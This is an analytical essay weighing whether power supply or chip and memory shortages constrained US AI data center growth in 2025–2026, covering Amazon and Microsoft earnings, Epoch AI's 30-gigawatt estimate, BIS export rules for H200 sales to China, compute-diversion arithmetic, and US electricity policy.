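Amazon reported on October 29, 2026 that it was installing an accelerator about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking up the capacity almost as fast as it was installed, according to a Chinese-language account of the call, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). That is about 6,200 accelerators a day, or 2.25 million a year. At the illustrative 1.5 kilowatts per chip, Amazon would need to add about 9 megawatts of facility power every day, or 3.4 gigawatts a year, though its own Trainium chips may need less. A company that can keep up this pace has not run out of powered space, although it might install chips faster if it had more.

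Revenue at Amazon's cloud division rose 39 percent in the third quarter of 2026, its fastest growth in almost five years (Financial Express, *Amazon Q3 operating income jumps 61% to $28.1 billion*, 2026). Revenue at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, grew 48 percent, and the company expected growth of 49 to 50 percent in the following quarter (Martin, *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*, 2026). Google's cloud revenue more than doubled.

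Such growth shows that neither electricity nor chips brought American AI expansion to a halt in 2026, but not which was scarcer. Part of the growth did not need new chips or new power. Microsoft said it had raised the output of its Copilot services fourfold since the start of the year by improving its chips, systems and software.

Order backlogs are weaker evidence of a chip shortage than they may seem, because cloud companies and chipmakers use the term differently. A cloud company's backlog is the value of contracts that customers have signed for future services. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, its earnings release for the third quarter of 2026, puts its backlog at $677 billion, up 73 percent in a year, and Amazon's was $578 billion. Microsoft's figure includes software subscriptions as well as computing, and in July the company expected to earn only about 30 percent of its backlog within twelve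 months. Microsoft will need both chips and buildings to meet the rest in later years. The backlogs of orders for Nvidia's newest chips, which the Institute for Progress cited, are more direct evidence of a chip shortage.

Google also sells its custom chips to other companies, and Amazon plans to offer its Trainium chips outside its own cloud by the end of 2027, saying customers have been asking for this. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Alphabet (Q3 Results)* (2026), a British investment firm's commentary on Google's parent company, warns that more expensive third-party capacity could reduce the cloud division's profits. Because Google sells chips while renting capacity from others, it seems to be shorter of powered space than of chips. But it may be selling chips to win customers from Nvidia, and the capacity it rents may come with chips already installed.

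### Memory and the price of components

The evidence for a chip limit grew stronger during 2026, and much of it concerns memory. The Daily Upside's *Microsoft Remains the Adult in the AI Room* attributes rising prices for personal computers and game consoles to a memory shortage caused by AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft's revenue from Windows licenses to computer makers and from devices fell 22 percent, and its Xbox hardware revenue fell 14 percent. The big manufacturers of high-bandwidth memory also make ordinary memory, so orders for data centers and laptops compete for the same factory capacity. In July Microsoft had already told investors that component prices were raising its capital spending, and Hood said the increases affected everybody.

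These prices are also evidence about the American power limit. If accelerators were going unused across the industry for lack of electricity, buyers should eventually order fewer of them, and the pressure on memory prices should ease. But consumers were still paying more in the autumn of 2026, a year after Nadella's remark, so buyers evidently expected to have somewhere to put the hardware. They may have been wrong, or may have ordered early because they feared higher prices, so this evidence is only suggestive.

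In July, Hood also said that prices on the spot market, where companies rent or buy computing hardware at short notice, showed that demand exceeded supply. She did not say which hardware she meant or how much its price had risen. A shortage of either chips or electricity could explain an increase, because a customer who rents a running accelerator pays for both the chip and the powered data center space it occupies.

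### Epoch AI's 30 gigawatts

One way to look for a national or global shortage is to add up the power that all existing accelerators would need and compare it with the power that data centers can supply. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI, has estimated the first half of that comparison. It took the number of chips of each type that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei sold from 2022 to 2025 and multiplied it by the chip's thermal design power, the most electricity the chip can handle at full load. It then multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and losses:

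power needed = 2.5 × (n₁ × t₁ + n₂ × t₂ + …)

Here n is the number of chips of one type and t is the rated power of each. A chip rated at 700 watts, for example, counts as 1.75 kilowatts. The result is about 30 gigawatts, of which the chips account for 12. Epoch AI compares this with New York State's peak electricity demand of about 31 gigawatts.

The estimate measures how much electricity the chips would need if they all ran at full load at once, not how much AI was using in 2025. It counts chips sold to all buyers, including Huawei's customers in China, whether the chips are in use or in a warehouse. The figures for the last quarter of 2025 are partly extrapolated. The multiplier comes from one recent Nvidia server system, the GB200 NVL72, and other facilities have different overheads.

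Any comparison of the chips' power demand with capacity in service is very sensitive to the overhead multiplier. Suppose the world's data centers could have supplied 27 gigawatts to AI chips at the end of 2025. An estimated demand of 30 gigawatts, based on an average multiplier of 2.5, would suggest that a tenth of all accelerators had no power. But if the average was actually 2.25, the same chips needed only 27 gigawatts and none were idle. The comparison cannot reveal a shortfall of that size unless the estimates of demand and capacity are both accurate to within a few percent.

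Published capacity figures are much less precise. Microsoft's cover all its computing, from email to AI, in every country where it operates. The company says it is adding about a gigawatt a quarter and is on course to double its capacity in two years, which implies that it started with roughly 8 gigawatts. Those 8 gigawatts can't be compared with Epoch's 30 without knowing how much of them powers AI chips. Epoch's figure is therefore a useful measure of how much power AI chips require, but it is not evidence of an American power shortage.

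### How both shortages can exist at once

Even perfect national totals would not settle the question. Take two companies, each with one site:

| | Company A | Company B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on hand | 100,000 | 60,000 | 160,000 |
| Chips the site can power | 80,000 | 90,000 | 170,000 |
| Chips running | 80,000 | 60,000 | 140,000 |

Company A is short of power and has 20,000 chips in storage, while company B is short of chips and has 30,000 empty powered places. Added together, they have 10,000 more places than chips, so the national totals make the country look slightly short of chips and don't show A's shortage of power. If A rented space from B, all 160,000 chips could run. Cloud companies already share some capacity through contracts, but these take time to negotiate and some workloads cannot move.

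The limiting factor also changes from one quarter to the next. A company that is short of power may become short of chips when it opens a large site, then short of power again when the next shipment of chips arrives.

Companies also plan their purchases so that neither chips nor electricity is left over, which makes it hard to tell which one limits growth. Hood told investors in July that Microsoft can wait to commit to its most expensive components because processors have relatively short lead times. Nadella had said in 2025 that the company buys new Nvidia chips every year rather than buying a single generation for all its gigawatts. Waiting makes particular sense for a company short of power, because each new generation does more work per watt, and a chip stored for a year may take the place of a more efficient one.

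A company that expects to have power for 300,000 chips next year will therefore order about 300,000, even if it would like to run 500,000. Power has limited its growth even though it has no idle chips, because it never ordered the other 200,000. In the formula for usable compute, q × min(N, P/w), N and P/w are then equal, so adding only chips or only power doesn't increase usable compute. The company has to add both, and it can grow only as fast as it can obtain the slower of the two.

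According to Hood, the limiting factor for Microsoft is the building. But a single buyer can get chips quickly by outbidding others, which doesn't increase the total that TSMC and the memory makers produce. The industry as a whole can therefore be short of chips even when its richest customers get theirs on time.

### Observations that would tell the two apart

Some measurements would separate the two limits better than executives' statements do.

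| Observation | If power is the tighter limit | If chips are the tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators delivered but not running | Many, with long waits | Few, with short waits |
| Powered halls standing empty | Few | Many |
| Price of an old chip sold without a place to run it | Low, because efficient new chips replace it | High |
| Rent for an old chip already running | High | High |
| Premium for a site with power available now | High and rising | Small |

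Some chips sit idle even when power is plentiful, because they take time to install. If Amazon's 6,200 accelerators a day each took 30 days to unpack, install and test, about 185,000 would be idle at any time without any power shortage. A count of unplugged chips is therefore useful evidence of a shortage only alongside the normal installation time, and Nadella gave neither figure.

High rents for old chips show that compute is scarce, but a shortage of either power or chips could cause them. The resale price of the same chips helps tell the two apart because it doesn't include powered space. An operator short of power gains by replacing old chips with more efficient ones, so the old chips should become cheap, while an operator short of chips keeps everything running. If old chips were expensive to rent but cheap to buy, powered space would be the scarce part of what renters pay for.

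The premium for a site that already has power is another measure of whether electricity or chips are the bottleneck. A company with AI chips in storage would pay far more for a data center it could use next month than for an identical one it could use in two years. If it were short of chips instead, it would have no reason to pay extra for the earlier date.

### The position in October 2026

Power and finished data center space probably limited Microsoft in 2025. Nadella and Hood said so within days of each other, and Hood was speaking to investors, whom companies cannot legally mislead. It is much less certain that the same limits applied to the United States as a whole, and by the end of October 2026 it was doubtful that they still applied even to Microsoft. By then the company was opening sites at a steady rate, putting new GPUs into service in about half the time, and paying more for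 components that every competitor also wanted.

In late 2026, a shortage of data-center space with power probably holds back some American AI companies and sites, while a shortage of chips and memory holds back others. The shortage of chips and memory appears to have become the more widespread constraint during the year. That ranking deserves low confidence because the companies' figures are worldwide, and the prices of unplugged chips and powered halls, which would settle it, are missing. Another round of late grid connections could also reverse the ranking within a few quarters.

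## Would a chip sold to China otherwise have run in America?

If most American AI companies are limited by electricity, the United States can sell AI chips to China without slowing its own AI growth, because the chips would otherwise sit idle.

A chip sold to China would not otherwise have run in America if American customers did not want it or the parts in it, or if they wanted it but could not have powered it. US export rules test only whether American customers wanted the chip, and so does the most detailed public study of diversion, by the Institute for Progress.

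### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened sales of the H200 to China. It allows case-by-case review of chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided they were already on sale in the United States. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes denial for shipments from other countries and for data centers that Chinese companies run abroad.

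Most of the conditions concern the buyer. The exporter must confirm that no military user will get the chips or rent them remotely, describe how the buyer screens its own customers, and have an American laboratory test a sample from each shipment. Three other conditions protect American supply.

One is a cap. The total TPP of a chip model exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the supplier has shipped to American customers for use in the United States, counted from the model's first shipment there. Since the comparison is within one model, half the TPP is normally half the units. The Institute for Progress estimated the resulting limit from sales of about 2.1 million H200s by the end of 2025, three quarters of them in the United States:

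2.1 million × 0.75 × 0.5 ≈ 787,500 H200s

Including AMD's chips and some allowance for undercounted sales, it put the cap at no more than about a million chips. The cap rises when Americans buy more of the same model, but they have nearly stopped buying H200s, so it will not rise much. By May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips requested, according to House committee records reported in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). Approvals were therefore already near the estimated cap, although not all the approved chips had necessarily been delivered.

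The cap is based on what Americans bought in the past, so it doesn't measure whether they are short of chips now. BIS relies on two certifications for that. The supply certification requires the exporter to show that its sales to China will not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, "taking into account normal lead times." The foundry certification requires it to show that the exports will not divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for users in the United States.

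Under a strict reading, the supply certification would be hard to give for newly made H200s, because Nvidia reportedly had a backlog of 3.6 million Blackwell chips in late 2025. But the phrase about lead times lets an exporter argue that a year's wait is not a delay if customers normally wait a year for a Blackwell. A weakness of the foundry certification is that Nvidia doesn't know what TSMC's and the memory makers' other customers have ordered. BIS can check the exporter's claims by any method it thinks appropriate, but the rule does not explain how BIS should measure diversion.

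The exporter must report its chip's peak power consumption, but none of the conditions concerns the American customer's electricity supply. An order from a company without power for its chips counts as much as one from a company with a powered data center ready for them. The certifications therefore protect American orders even when filling them would not add to the computing capacity running in America. If the United States were severely short of power, BIS could refuse a sale to China to reserve chips that an American customer would have put in storage.

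### The GAIN AI Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act

Before BIS issued its rule, members of Congress had tried to give American buyers priority by law. The *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025) would have required exporters to certify that Americans had priority in acquiring advanced AI chips. The Senate put its own version into the annual defense bill it passed on October 9, 2025. According to the legal news site Mondaq, that version required exporters to offer Americans first refusal, have no backlog of American requests, and expect the export not to create one. The act also had a fair-pricing provision to stop suppliers from offering Chinese buyers a better deal.

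The White House and Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, urged Republican senators to drop it, and Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that the administration thought it would undermine the plan to sell American chips around the world. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the act would revive key features of the AI Diffusion Rule and cover even older chips. Legislators removed it from the final defense law in late 2025.

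Huang's position was close to the bill's stated purpose. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025), he told reporters in December 2025 that American companies should have "the best and the most and first." Nvidia's objection makes sense if giving Americans priority would rarely matter because chips designed for China are separate products. A critic quoted in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* rejected that distinction because both kinds of chip use the same components and factories.

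The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The bill would require export licenses for chips above one performance threshold and ban sales of chips above a higher threshold to countries of concern. Congress could block a license by joint resolution. The January version would also have revoked existing licenses until the administration delivered a strategy on AI exports, with an exemption for trusted American companies that kept control of their chips abroad (MS NOW's *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips*).

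In early December 2026 the act was close to passing. The last committee chairman whose consent was needed had agreed to attach it to the final defense bill, people familiar with the talks told Eastland (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

A power shortage in America would have removed much of the GAIN AI Act's purpose, because a right of first refusal is of little use to a buyer who cannot power the chips. The ban in the AI OVERWATCH Act, however, depends on a chip's performance, so it would apply even if thousands of Blackwells sat unused in Virginia for lack of electricity.

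### Chips already in stock

The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (March 2026) offers BIS a method for measuring diversion. The method separates chips Nvidia has already made from chips it would have to make for China.

Selling a chip from stock to China diverts it from America if an American customer would have bought it at the same price. Nvidia reportedly held 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025. It made about 250,000 more by early March 2026, for a total stock of about 950,000 if none had been sold. Recorded sales of the H100 and H200 combined fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. The Institute for Progress concluded that public evidence of diversion from this stock was weak.

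The main doubt is whether some Americans would have bought H200s at the Chinese price. Chinese buyers were reportedly paying about $27,000 per H200, while American online sellers asked $30,000 to $34,000. But large American customers could reportedly get them for as little as $17,000 to $19,000 and still bought few. The question could be answered only with private order books, so the study lists questions about orders, prices and delivery times for BIS to put to exporters.

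The same figures suggest that many companies lacked buildings with enough electricity to run more chips. While sales of new H200s collapsed, the median price of renting one that was already running rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 a year later. At $4.00, a chip rented around the clock brings in about $35,000 a year, more than its purchase price, before the cost of electricity, servers and the building. A company with an empty powered hall and a long wait for Blackwells would seem to have had good reason to buy H200s in the meantime, but few companies did.

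Other explanations are possible. Large customers pay less than the posted hourly rates, and buyers may have expected rents to fall once more Blackwells were running. Nvidia may also have held some of the stock for China. Still, the pattern fits a power shortage better than a shortage of every kind of chip, and the chips sold from old stock are the least likely to have otherwise run in America.

### New production

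The Institute for Progress sets three conditions for when selling new chips to China reduces the American supply. American and Chinese orders must compete for at least one manufacturing input, that input must be scarce, and it must be likely to have gone into chips for American customers otherwise. The institute finds strong evidence for all three in 2026.

On shared inputs, it distinguishes between chips that use the same part and chips that use different parts made on the same equipment.

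| Input | What the H200 uses | Chips that use the same part or process | Chips that share much of the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | TSMC's 4N process | None of the leading rivals | Blackwell, Vera Rubin, Google's TPU v7 |
| High-bandwidth memory | HBM3e in stacks of eight layers | B200, MI325X, TPU v7 | Vera Rubin, Amazon's Trainium3 |
| Advanced packaging | CoWoS-S | TPU v7, AMD's MI355X | Blackwell, Vera Rubin |

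The H200 and the B200 compete most directly for memory. Nvidia can put a stack it bought for one chip into the other without any supplier changing its production. Competition for wafers takes longer to have an effect. TSMC says 85 to 90 percent of its tools are common to these advanced processes, and it has been converting older lines to 3 nanometers, so continued H200 production could delay that conversion. The case that the two chips compete for packaging is weaker, because the American company Amkor reportedly does most of the packaging for the H200s bound for China.

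Wafers, memory and packaging were all scarce. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for its 3-nanometer wafers was three times its capacity. Micron could meet only half to two thirds of its customers' demand for memory, and SK Hynix had sold nearly all of its 2026 output in advance. Nvidia reportedly confirmed that CoWoS packaging was oversubscribed until at least the middle of 2026.

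The best evidence of where the inputs would otherwise have gone is a pause in H200 production. In early March 2026, Nvidia reportedly stopped making H200s while it waited for Beijing to approve imports, and used the capacity for Vera Rubin chips instead. It resumed H200 production a few weeks later. This shows Nvidia actually switching production from one chip to the other, whereas most of the study's other evidence consists of statements that demand is high.

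A later statement by Nvidia supports this. In November 2026 new American rules barred advanced chips from foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers remotely, and the investment bank Jefferies forecast that this would cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the rules would not reduce revenue because of the backlog for Vera Rubin and similar chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If she is right, Nvidia can soon sell the chips refused to Chinese users to other buyers. But those buyers may be outside America, and they may order chips before they have the power to run them.

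The inputs might also have gone into something other than AI chips. If Nvidia obtained extra wafers and packaging instead of using what it had already booked, TSMC might have supplied less to Apple, and the cost would have fallen on phone buyers. The Institute for Progress mentions this case. Although the United States would lose no AI compute, the January rule treats this as diversion too, because its definition of advanced chips includes phone processors.

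### How many B200s an H200 costs

The arithmetic starts from memory. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM3e and a B200 uses eight. If the supply of stacks is fixed, each H200 made for China displaces:

6 / 8 = 0.75 of a B200

The comparison of performance uses TFLOPS, or trillions of arithmetic operations per second, on 8-bit numbers. A B200 delivers about 4,500 and an H200 about 1,979. The American loss for each exported H200 is therefore:

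0.75 × 4,500 = 3,375 TFLOPS

Dividing this by the 1,979 TFLOPS that China gains gives the study's ratio of about 1.7 to 1. Its ratio is almost 2 to 1 for AMD's MI355X and Amazon's Trainium3, and nearly 2.6 to 1 for Microsoft's Maia 200, though not all of these chips use the same 8-bit format.

The Institute for Progress presents these ratios as upper bounds. If extra production supplied about 41 percent of the memory for the exported H200s, the American loss would only equal the Chinese gain. That much extra production was unlikely in 2026. Samsung planned to expand its capacity by nearly 50 percent by the end of the year, but it had only about a fifth of the market and intended most of the new capacity for the next generation of memory. New SK Hynix and Micron factories were not due to reach mass production before 2027.

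The ratio also applies only to new chips. Suppose Nvidia exported 700,000 H200s from old stock, which no American company wanted, and the 250,000 made in early 2026. China would gain 950,000 × 1,979 TFLOPS, while the United States would lose 250,000 × 3,375 TFLOPS. The American loss would be about 45 percent of the Chinese gain, even if American companies had power for every displaced B200.

### Adding the electricity limit

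What follows is an original calculation that uses the study's figures but drops the assumption that every displaced B200 would have run. Let f be the share of the displaced B200s that American buyers could have powered. The American loss per exported H200 is then 3,375 × f, and it exceeds the Chinese gain only if:

3,375 × f > 1,979, so f > 0.59 (approximately)

| Share that could be powered (f) | B200s that would have run, per 100,000 H200s exported | American loss per H200 (TFLOPS) | Chinese gain per H200 (TFLOPS) | Loss divided by gain |
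|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75,000 | 3,375 | 1,979 | 1.71 |
| 0.8 | 60,000 | 2,700 | 1,979 | 1.36 |
| 0.586 | 44,000 | 1,979 | 1,979 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 22,500 | 1,013 | 1,979 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,979 | 0 |

Selling new H200s reduces US compute in every row except the bottom one. Even there, each chip sold narrows the absolute gap between the two countries' compute by 1,979 TFLOPS, compared with 5,354 in the top row. At the break-even point of 0.59, the United States loses as much compute as China gains, but a government that cares only about its lead would object to the sale at any value of f.

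The calculation also assumes that the H200 runs in China. Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong, awaiting permission to enter the mainland. While a newly made H200 sits there, China gains nothing from it, but America still loses any B200 it displaced that would have had power.

Nobody has measured f, and the share of all American accelerators that are running would be a poor substitute, because f depends only on the chips that would have been delivered next. Suppose 95 percent of a country's chips are running and Nvidia always serves customers with finished buildings first. If sales to China leave Nvidia short of B200s, only customers whose buildings are late will miss out, and f could be close to zero. If Nvidia instead cut every order by the same proportion, f would depend on how many of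 its customers had space ready.

By late 2026, the shortage of chips and memory was likely more widespread in America than the shortage of electricity. If so, f was probably above 0.59 for new production. That estimate is only as reliable as the evidence about which shortage was worse. BIS could improve the estimate by asking when the site meant for an American order will have power. The Institute for Progress's draft questions cover where the chips would go, but not whether the site would be ready.

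### Replacing old chips

Even a buyer with no spare electricity can use a B200 by unplugging something older. Let k be the number of times more work the new chip does for each watt. When it takes over the power of older chips, their output falls by 1/k of what the new chip adds, so the site keeps a net gain of:

1 − 1/k

If k is 1.6, the site gains 37.5 percent of the new chip's output. If every buyer without room for extra chips uses its B200s this way, the United States loses more than China gains once f exceeds about 0.34, instead of 0.59. If k is above about 2.4, the United States loses more even when f is zero.

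NVIDIA (2025) claims that Blackwell does ten times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation. The figure comes from a benchmark of running trained models, which depends on memory and networking as well as arithmetic, so it should not be combined with the peak TFLOPS above. But if buyers saw even a third of that improvement, a shortage of electricity would be a reason to want more B200s.

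Operators do not seem to have replaced many old chips by early 2026. Nvidia executives said in February that much of the company's six-year-old Ampere line was sold out in the cloud, and Google reported that its eight-year-old processors were fully in use. A company short of power would probably retire such chips if it could get enough Blackwells, so their continued use suggests that new chips were scarce, although the unsold H200s suggest the opposite. Blackwells could have been scarce while H200s went unsold if buyers short of power wanted nothing older than a Blackwell. Some old chips may also have stayed in use because their data halls lack the cooling for newer servers and would have to be rebuilt.

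### Late buildings

A chip in storage this year may run next year, so an f measured on one date understates what the buyer loses. Suppose a B200 lasts four years and the building meant for it opens a year late. If the chip goes to a Chinese customer instead and the buyer never gets a replacement, the buyer loses three of the four years of work, or 75 percent, which is still above the break-even point.

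The buyer may still get a replacement, however, because the Institute for Progress describes the displaced B200s as delayed, not canceled. If the replacement arrives before the building opens, the buyer loses nothing and may receive a newer, more efficient chip. If it arrives a year after the opening, the buyer loses one year of work. On these assumptions, the American loss per exported H200 is 3,375 TFLOPS for one year, while an H200 that also lasts four years gives China 1,979 TFLOPS for all four. China's total gain is then more than twice the American loss, although during the year the American buyer goes without, America loses 1.7 times as much as China gains.

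Which comparison matters depends on why one wants the lead. Wildeford wants to protect it through a critical period, so a year's loss at 1.7 to 1 is serious and the chip's total output over four years matters less. Someone who expects AI's benefits to come from steady use over many years would give the total more weight.

### Chips that would have gone to other countries

Some of the displaced chips would never have gone to the United States. The Institute for Progress puts the American share of the world's AI compute at roughly 75 percent. If the same share of the displaced B200s would have gone to American sites, f for those sites would have to exceed about 0.78 for the United States to lose more than China gained.

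That way of counting ignores who uses the chips abroad. American companies also build data centers in other countries, and some of the chips there serve users in the United States. The January rule protects only orders for use in the United States, though the study notes that chips abroad might qualify if Americans use them remotely. For a company short of electricity, a foreign site with power may be the quickest way to start using a B200, so a chip that Virginia could not have powered might have run for the same company in an allied country. If compute used by American companies and allies counts toward the American side, f should include every displaced chip that could have run outside China. An electricity shortage at home would then mean that the sale takes no compute from the American side only if allied countries also had no powered space for the chips.

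## Electricity as part of the race with China in US policy, 2024–2026

Federal policy partly determines whether American buyers have power for their chips. Since 2024 two administrations have tried to get data centers more electricity by easing permits, offering federal land and pressing for changes in grid rules. Both argued that America had to stay ahead in AI, but China's electricity supply became a central part of the argument only in 2025.

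### Keeping data centers in America

The early worry was that American companies would build their data centers abroad. In a 2024 paper, IFP estimated that AI data centers worldwide could need more than 130 gigawatts (GW) of additional power by 2030, while forecasters expected American generation to grow by only 30 GW. It concluded that most new AI capacity would have to go abroad unless America built faster, and cited a 5 GW campus proposed in Brazil. It also argued that models trained in America would be harder for countries such as China to steal. Because the paper compared worldwide demand with American supply, its figures support the claim that America could not host all the new capacity, but not the stronger claim that it would fall behind.

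In September 2024 the White House (2024) met company leaders, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Sam Altman, and set up a task force on AI data centers. Jake Sullivan, who had called for the largest possible lead in chips, and the commerce secretary, whose department runs the export controls, also took part in the meeting. The White House announced other, modest measures as well. The Energy Department would help developers find loans and reuse closed coal plants, which already have grid connections, and the Army Corps of Engineers would identify permits that could speed construction. The published account mentions leading the world but not China. The following month the White House (2024) called AI leadership a national security imperative, but promised to pursue it with clean energy and without raising Americans' costs.

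China's power supply entered the US policy debate in January 2025, in the White House's *AI Assessment* (2025). The *AI Assessment* cited the clean generation China had added in 2023 as evidence of how quickly China could bring power online, and said its regional grids were younger than those elsewhere and needed less investment. It projected that data centers would use 7 to 12 percent of American electricity by 2028, up from 4.4 percent in 2023.

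On January 14, 2025, the day the assessment came out, President Biden signed the order *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). It required the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three federal sites where private companies could build data centers able to train leading models. The government aimed to finish permitting by the end of 2025 and have the sites running by the end of 2027. Developers had to match their demand with new clean generation and pay for the infrastructure themselves. Biden's security reasons were to keep powerful AI systems from adversaries and to avoid depending on other countries' infrastructure.

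His administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule for chips in the same month. The rule limited where accelerators could go outside America, complementing the measure that made room for them at home.

### Trump's emergency and the Action Plan

President Trump declared an energy emergency on his first day in office. The White House's *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (2025) says that American technological leadership depends on a reliable supply of electricity, but it does not mention AI or China by name. The order told agencies to use emergency powers to approve energy projects, and to shorten reviews under the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act, but it did not fund any power plants. Its definition of energy includes coal, gas, uranium, geothermal heat and hydropower but leaves out wind and solar. Trump extended the emergency in January 2026, according to the Federal Register's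 *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Energy* (2026).

In July 2025, the U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* made the comparison with China directly. Officials wrote that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly built out its grid, and that AI dominance depended on reversing this "troubling trend." The claim about America is too strong, since American companies built more than 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005 alone, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. The CSIS paper makes the firmer point that U.S. electricity consumption has barely grown since 2007, so utilities and regulators lost the habit of planning for growth.

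The plan proposed exempting routine data center work from detailed review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions. It also recommended delaying power plant closures, getting more out of existing transmission lines, and giving priority for grid connections to "dispatchable" plants, which can produce power on demand. It suggested that large users could reduce their consumption or run their backup generators when the grid was under strain.

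Trump signed an order on permitting the same day. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* defines a data center project as one that requires more than 100 megawatts (MW) of new load for AI, enough for about 67,000 accelerators at the illustrative 1.5 kilowatts each. The order opens federal land to such projects. It also directs the Commerce Department to arrange loans, grants and tax incentives for them and for related power and chip projects, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). Akin's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI* (2025) notes that Trump revoked Biden's order, which had required companies to pay the costs themselves.

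Federal permitting reform can address only some of the obstacles. According to the Biden White House's assessment, the federal government does not expressly regulate data centers. The National Environmental Policy Act applies when a project needs federal money, land or approval, as some transmission lines do. State and local governments control zoning, and utilities and grid operators decide when a site gets electricity.

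Other federal decisions worked against the plan. In *Trump's AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid*, Plautz and Marshall (2025) reported that the tax law Trump had signed earlier that month cut support for wind and solar, which with batteries had made up more than 80 percent of new American generation in 2024. The research firm BloombergNEF expected the law to reduce additions of wind, solar and storage through 2030 by 23 percent, or about 117 GW. On the day the plan appeared, the Energy Department withdrew a conditional loan for Grain Belt Express, a large transmission line meant to carry power from the Great Plains to eastern cities. In *Losing the AI Race*, the campaign group Climate Power accused Trump of sabotaging America's bid for AI supremacy and ceding the future to Beijing.

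### Who connects, and who pays

States and utilities have traditionally handled data centers' connections to the grid, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale power and transmission between states. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC to set national rules for connecting large users, defined as those above 20 MW. Under the proposal, these users would pay for the grid upgrades they required, and those willing to cut their consumption on request could get a faster review. In December FERC ordered PJM, northern Virginia's grid operator, to write clearer rules for data centers that share a site with a power plant.

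In January 2026, the White House and governors from PJM's region urged PJM to hold a special auction in which technology companies would sign 15-year contracts to pay for new power plants. PJM's board published its own plan that month, under which large new users would either bring their own generation or be among the first to lose power in a shortage.

Trump preferred AI companies to supply their own electricity. In December 2025 he wrote that big AI plants under construction in America would produce their own power (Schemmel, *Trump says every AI plant being built in US will be self-sustaining*, 2025). In March 2026 he held a roundtable on the same theme (Senate Democrats, *President Trump Delivers Remarks at an Energy Ratepayer Protection Roundtable*, 2026). The companies' promise to cover the cost of their own power became known as the ratepayer protection pledge. In July he explained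 the pledge's political appeal, saying that if companies build their own power plants, "this way nobody can complain" (Senate Democrats, *President Trump Discusses the Ratepayer Protect Pledge at the EPA*, 2026).

The companies had good reason to agree. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, modeled a 100 MW American data center worth about $10 billion over its life:

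| Change | Loss in lifetime value |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| State tax incentives disappear | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Electricity costs less than 5 percent of annual revenue in their main scenario, so an operator can pay twice the usual price and still make more money if it opens a year sooner. They acknowledge that the model relies on public data and many contestable assumptions. But if it is roughly right, a company that can pay to get power early loses little by signing the pledge. The same figures weaken the case for federal subsidies, and Phillips-Robins and his colleagues advise governments to shorten approvals instead of spending public money on a profitable industry.

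A company that pays for a power plant to run its data center can still raise costs for other electricity customers. The data center may rely on the grid as a backup, and a company that buys gas turbines competes for them with utilities that serve households.

### OpenAI's 100 gigawatts

In October 2025 OpenAI urged the US government to aim for 100 GW of new generating capacity a year. It said China had added 429 GW in 2024, compared with 51 GW in the United States, and called the difference an "electron gap." China reportedly added 543 GW in 2025.

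Both Chinese figures match official data to within rounding. China's National Energy Administration put total capacity at about 2,920 GW at the end of 2023, 3,350 GW a year later and 3,890 GW at the end of 2025, increases of 430 and 540 GW. CSIS puts the American total at 1,318 GW. When a report in December 2025 put China's capacity at more than double America's, Trump called it "WRONG," according to Schemmel.

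In July 2025, Trump promised that America would build as much new generating capacity as China that year. China added 543 GW, and matching that would have meant expanding America's total capacity by about two fifths in twelve months.

Installed capacity is a poor measure of the electricity a data center can count on, because wind and solar plants often run well below it. Grid planners therefore count only the share of each type of plant's capacity that is likely to be available when supply is tightest. PJM counts nuclear plants at 95 percent of their capacity, coal at 84, gas at 78, onshore wind at 34 and solar at 13. CSIS applied these percentages to the whole country and found that effective capacity had stagnated since 2010, although installed capacity had grown by 172 GW.

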